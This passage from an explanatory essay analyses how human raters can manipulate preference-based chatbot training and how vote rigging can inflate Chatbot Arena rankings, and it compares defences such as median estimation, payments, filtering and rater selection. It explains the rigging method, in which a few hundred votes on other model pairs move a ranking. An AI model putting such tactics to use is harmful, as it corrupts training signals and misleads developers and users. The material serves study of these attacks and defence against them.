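Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the company can adjust each feature of the chatbot's average behaviour separately, such as making responses longer without making them more formal. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error. It takes the median weight for each feature, then looks for the chatbot that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

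Suppose five raters' weights on length are −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5, so the company would lengthen the responses using either one. If the first rater claims a weight of −10, the average falls to −1.3 and the company would shorten the responses, but the median stays at 0.5. The first rater can move the median only by claiming a weight above 0.5, which would raise it when the rater wants it lower. The median peak gave voters the same protection when they chose a playground budget.

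This protection can fail if the company cannot adjust features separately. Suppose it has to choose between d and e, and three raters have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) on the two features. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, which give d a score of 0.45 and e a score of 0.375. The first rater prefers e because they value it at 0.75 and d at 0.70. If they claim not to care about the second feature, its median falls to zero and e wins.

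Even when the assumption holds, honesty is only approximately the best choice, because errors in estimating the weights can change a median. With d features and n comparisons, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The limit also depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover all the chatbots the company might train, because a lie could lead to any of them. Guarantees for ordinary training usually need good coverage of only the best chatbot.

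If all raters are honest, the shortfall from the best possible average reward has an upper bound that grows with √(d/k) + k√(d/n). If a company doubles the number of raters (k), it needs four times as many comparisons from each (n) to keep the second term from rising. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best possible result as raters and comparisons increase.

The proof of that conclusion relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which is true if their weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 70 percent of raters have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 30 percent have a weight of 1. The average is 0.23, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters the company hires in those proportions. The method would then reduce a feature that the raters, on average, want more of.

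### When exaggeration pays

Companies usually pool everyone's comparisons instead of estimating each rater's weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask what raters could gain under pooled training by tailoring their answers to how the company uses them. In their model, the finished system repeatedly chooses between two options, facing the same mix of choices that the raters judged. They prove that the system has the same effect on each person's welfare as picking a rater at random for each choice and doing what that rater would do.

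Raters can gain influence by being more consistent than their preferences warrant. Suppose a rater's reward for one response is one point higher than for another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rater would choose the better response 73 percent of the time. If they choose it every time, their preference appears much stronger than it is. In a pool of 100 equally weighted raters, this raises the response's share of the choices by 0.27 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater with noisy answers can always gain a little more by exaggerating further, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal. The gain is small in a large pool, though, and a paid rater may care more about its size than its existence.

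If honest raters always choose the response they prefer, they cannot exaggerate their preferences. Reversing a choice only makes the system more likely to do what they dislike, so pooled training becomes strategyproof.

Raters 1 and 2 also had clear preferences, yet they gained by lying, because the company in that example wanted the single answer with the highest score and they could help a by damaging b's record against c. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system sometimes has to choose between b and c, and raters 1 and 2 are worse off when it picks c. Suppose rater 1 values a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0, and each pair comes up once. If everyone is honest, rater 1 can expect 0.8 points more than from random choices. If raters 1 and 2 lie about b and c, the advantage falls to 0.4. A real chatbot composes its own responses, and training pushes it towards high scores, so the reassuring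 result may not apply there.

A company could also adopt the random draw as its rule, settling each choice as a randomly selected rater would. Exaggeration then has no effect, because only the direction of a preference matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match this lottery's effect on everyone's welfare as closely as the company likes. The lottery can lose almost all the possible welfare if a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, a case the median also handles badly.

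The loss from the lottery was limited on existing data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But both the lottery and ordinary pooled training would have left some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data worse off than under a model that chose at random.

The chatbot data contain about 57 comparisons per person, and the analysis uses 15 features, so the k√(d/n) term in the median method's guarantee is roughly 1,200. A bound that large is unlikely to guarantee anything useful, although the method might do better than its guarantee.

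Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproof training in a way that closely matches budget equilibria. A method is strategyproof exactly when every rater has a menu of possible systems that their own report cannot change, and the company deploys a system that is each rater's favourite on their own menu. These menus are budget sets, and raters have no reason to lie because they cannot influence their own menus.

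### Paying for honest comparisons

Several proposals from 2024 use payments to encourage honesty. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, these proposals often extend the VCG mechanism to training with human feedback. VCG charges people for the loss their presence causes others, so if it were applied directly, raters would pay the company.

In the example with d and e, the company would choose e if rater 2 were absent. Rater 2's presence lowers the chosen response's value to rater 1 by 0.25, so rater 2 owes 0.25. If rater 1 is honest, they owe nothing, because rater 2 gets their preferred response anyway. If rater 1 lies, the company chooses e and rater 2 loses 0.5, so rater 1 owes 0.5. The response is worth 0.75 to rater 1, which leaves them with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they would get by being honest.

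Raters expect wages, so the company could pay everyone a fixed fee and deduct the charge. This preserves the incentive as long as the fee does not depend on what the rater reports. But the company would have to estimate how much money the chatbot's behavior is worth to each rater, and the charges would reflect only losses to other raters, not to the chatbot's users. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

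A company can also reward accurate raters with influence. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed a system that identifies the most accurate rater over time and adjusts each rater's weight accordingly. They assume that raters want to influence the estimated scores, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about the resulting chatbot. Rewarding accuracy makes more sense for questions of fact than for questions of taste.

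### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that shows users responses from two anonymous models and asks which is better. It ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the votes. A high rank is good publicity, so some people have a motive to cheat.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how easily rigged votes could improve a model's ranking. They used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid contaminating the real ranking. They treated 90 percent of the votes as the existing record and used the rest to represent other users voting at the same time as the riggers.

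Huang and colleagues had earlier found that raising a model by one place takes more than 10,000 votes if it ranks low and more than 20,000 if it ranks high. They assumed that the cheat acts only when the favoured model appears, which happens in about 1 percent of contests. But votes on other pairs also affect its rank, just as the comparisons between b and c affected whether a came first. Min and colleagues used this to improve models' ranks with only hundreds of rigged votes, fewer than one for every 1,700 in the record. In one demonstration, rigging raised a model by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

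Chatbot Arena already looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discards votes if a response reveals which model wrote it. Min and colleagues think daily limits on votes from one internet address could stop a campaign that needs 10,000 votes. These limits would be less of an obstacle to a campaign that needs only a few hundred. The researchers also tested several defences and concluded that the site still needs better protection. They had warned its operators in September 2024.

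These votes were simulated, and Chatbot Arena's users are not paid raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what raters could gain by lying, and Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate preferences from existing choices, assuming that people made them sincerely. None of the three teams observed a paid rater misreporting to influence a model, so their work shows that the opportunity exists but not how often anyone takes it.

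### What each defence would prove

Identity checks can show that every set of comparisons came from a different, eligible person. This would make rigging a public ranking harder, because a cheater would need many accomplices instead of many accounts. But it would not show that the comparisons were sincere. Raters 1 and 2 would pass the checks, because they are real people who each judged each pair only once.

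Outlier filtering can show that the remaining comparisons passed some test. Repeated questions help find careless raters. In the kidney data, for example, people changed their answers to 6.9 percent of repeated questions. But a rater who exaggerates by being perfectly consistent would pass more easily than an honest rater with a weak preference.

Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority is worse. If the company dropped the two people on Ballots 1 who rank a last, a would have six wins, b three and c none. The filter would change the winner from b to a even though all five raters were honest. An outsider would need to know at least that the company had chosen the filtering test before it saw the comparisons.

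Robust aggregation limits how much damage false comparisons can do. Some methods guarantee a good result as long as no more than a given share of the data is false. An outsider can check this guarantee but can't check whether the false share is really that small. The outsider can also use the win totals to work out how fragile a result is. On Ballots 1, b leads a by seven wins to six, so reversing one comparison between them would put a ahead. A lead of thousands of wins would be more convincing, unless many raters had coordinated their answers.

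If the method is strategyproof and public, and a proof of training shows that the company used it, the outsider can conclude that raters who care only about the chatbot's behaviour had nothing to gain by lying. Raters may still have lied because they misunderstood the method or because somebody bribed them.

A neural network that has learned its own rule is harder to trust, because its developers usually have to test for truthfulness. An and Du describe how, for auctions, a program searches for profitable lies and training penalises the network for the largest gain the program finds. If the search is weak, the network can seem truthful during training and then fail against a stronger search.

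### Choosing the raters

None of these defences restricts whom the company hires. Suppose it had hired four people who rank the answers a, b, c and only one who ranks them b, c, a. Answer a would then have eight wins, b six and c one. Replacing one rater therefore changes the result from b to a, even though every comparison is honest and the count is correct.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that economists have concentrated too much on tactical voting, which is only one way to manipulate a collective decision. The designers of an AI system also decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can restrict the choices on offer or ask loaded questions. They cannot make these decisions by consulting society's combined values, because those values depend on the decisions. Several options may be ethically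 defensible, so a designer can pick the one that favours the result they want and still justify it.

Outsiders can also change what people sincerely want. Baum counts both disinformation and ethics teaching as manipulation in this broad sense, and argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good manipulation from bad. If a misleading advertising campaign changed raters' minds, they would report their new preferences honestly, and even a strategyproof method would pass the campaign's effect on to the chatbot.

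In ordinary pooled training, the choice of raters also determines how much weight different preferences get. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the company makes this choice whether or not it sees it as a choice. To make the selection easier to check, the company could publish a commitment to a list of eligible people and then use public random numbers to select raters from it. Outsiders could then verify that the company had not handpicked the raters to suit itself. The company would still have decided who was on the list, and the people who declined to take part might have preferred a different chatbot.
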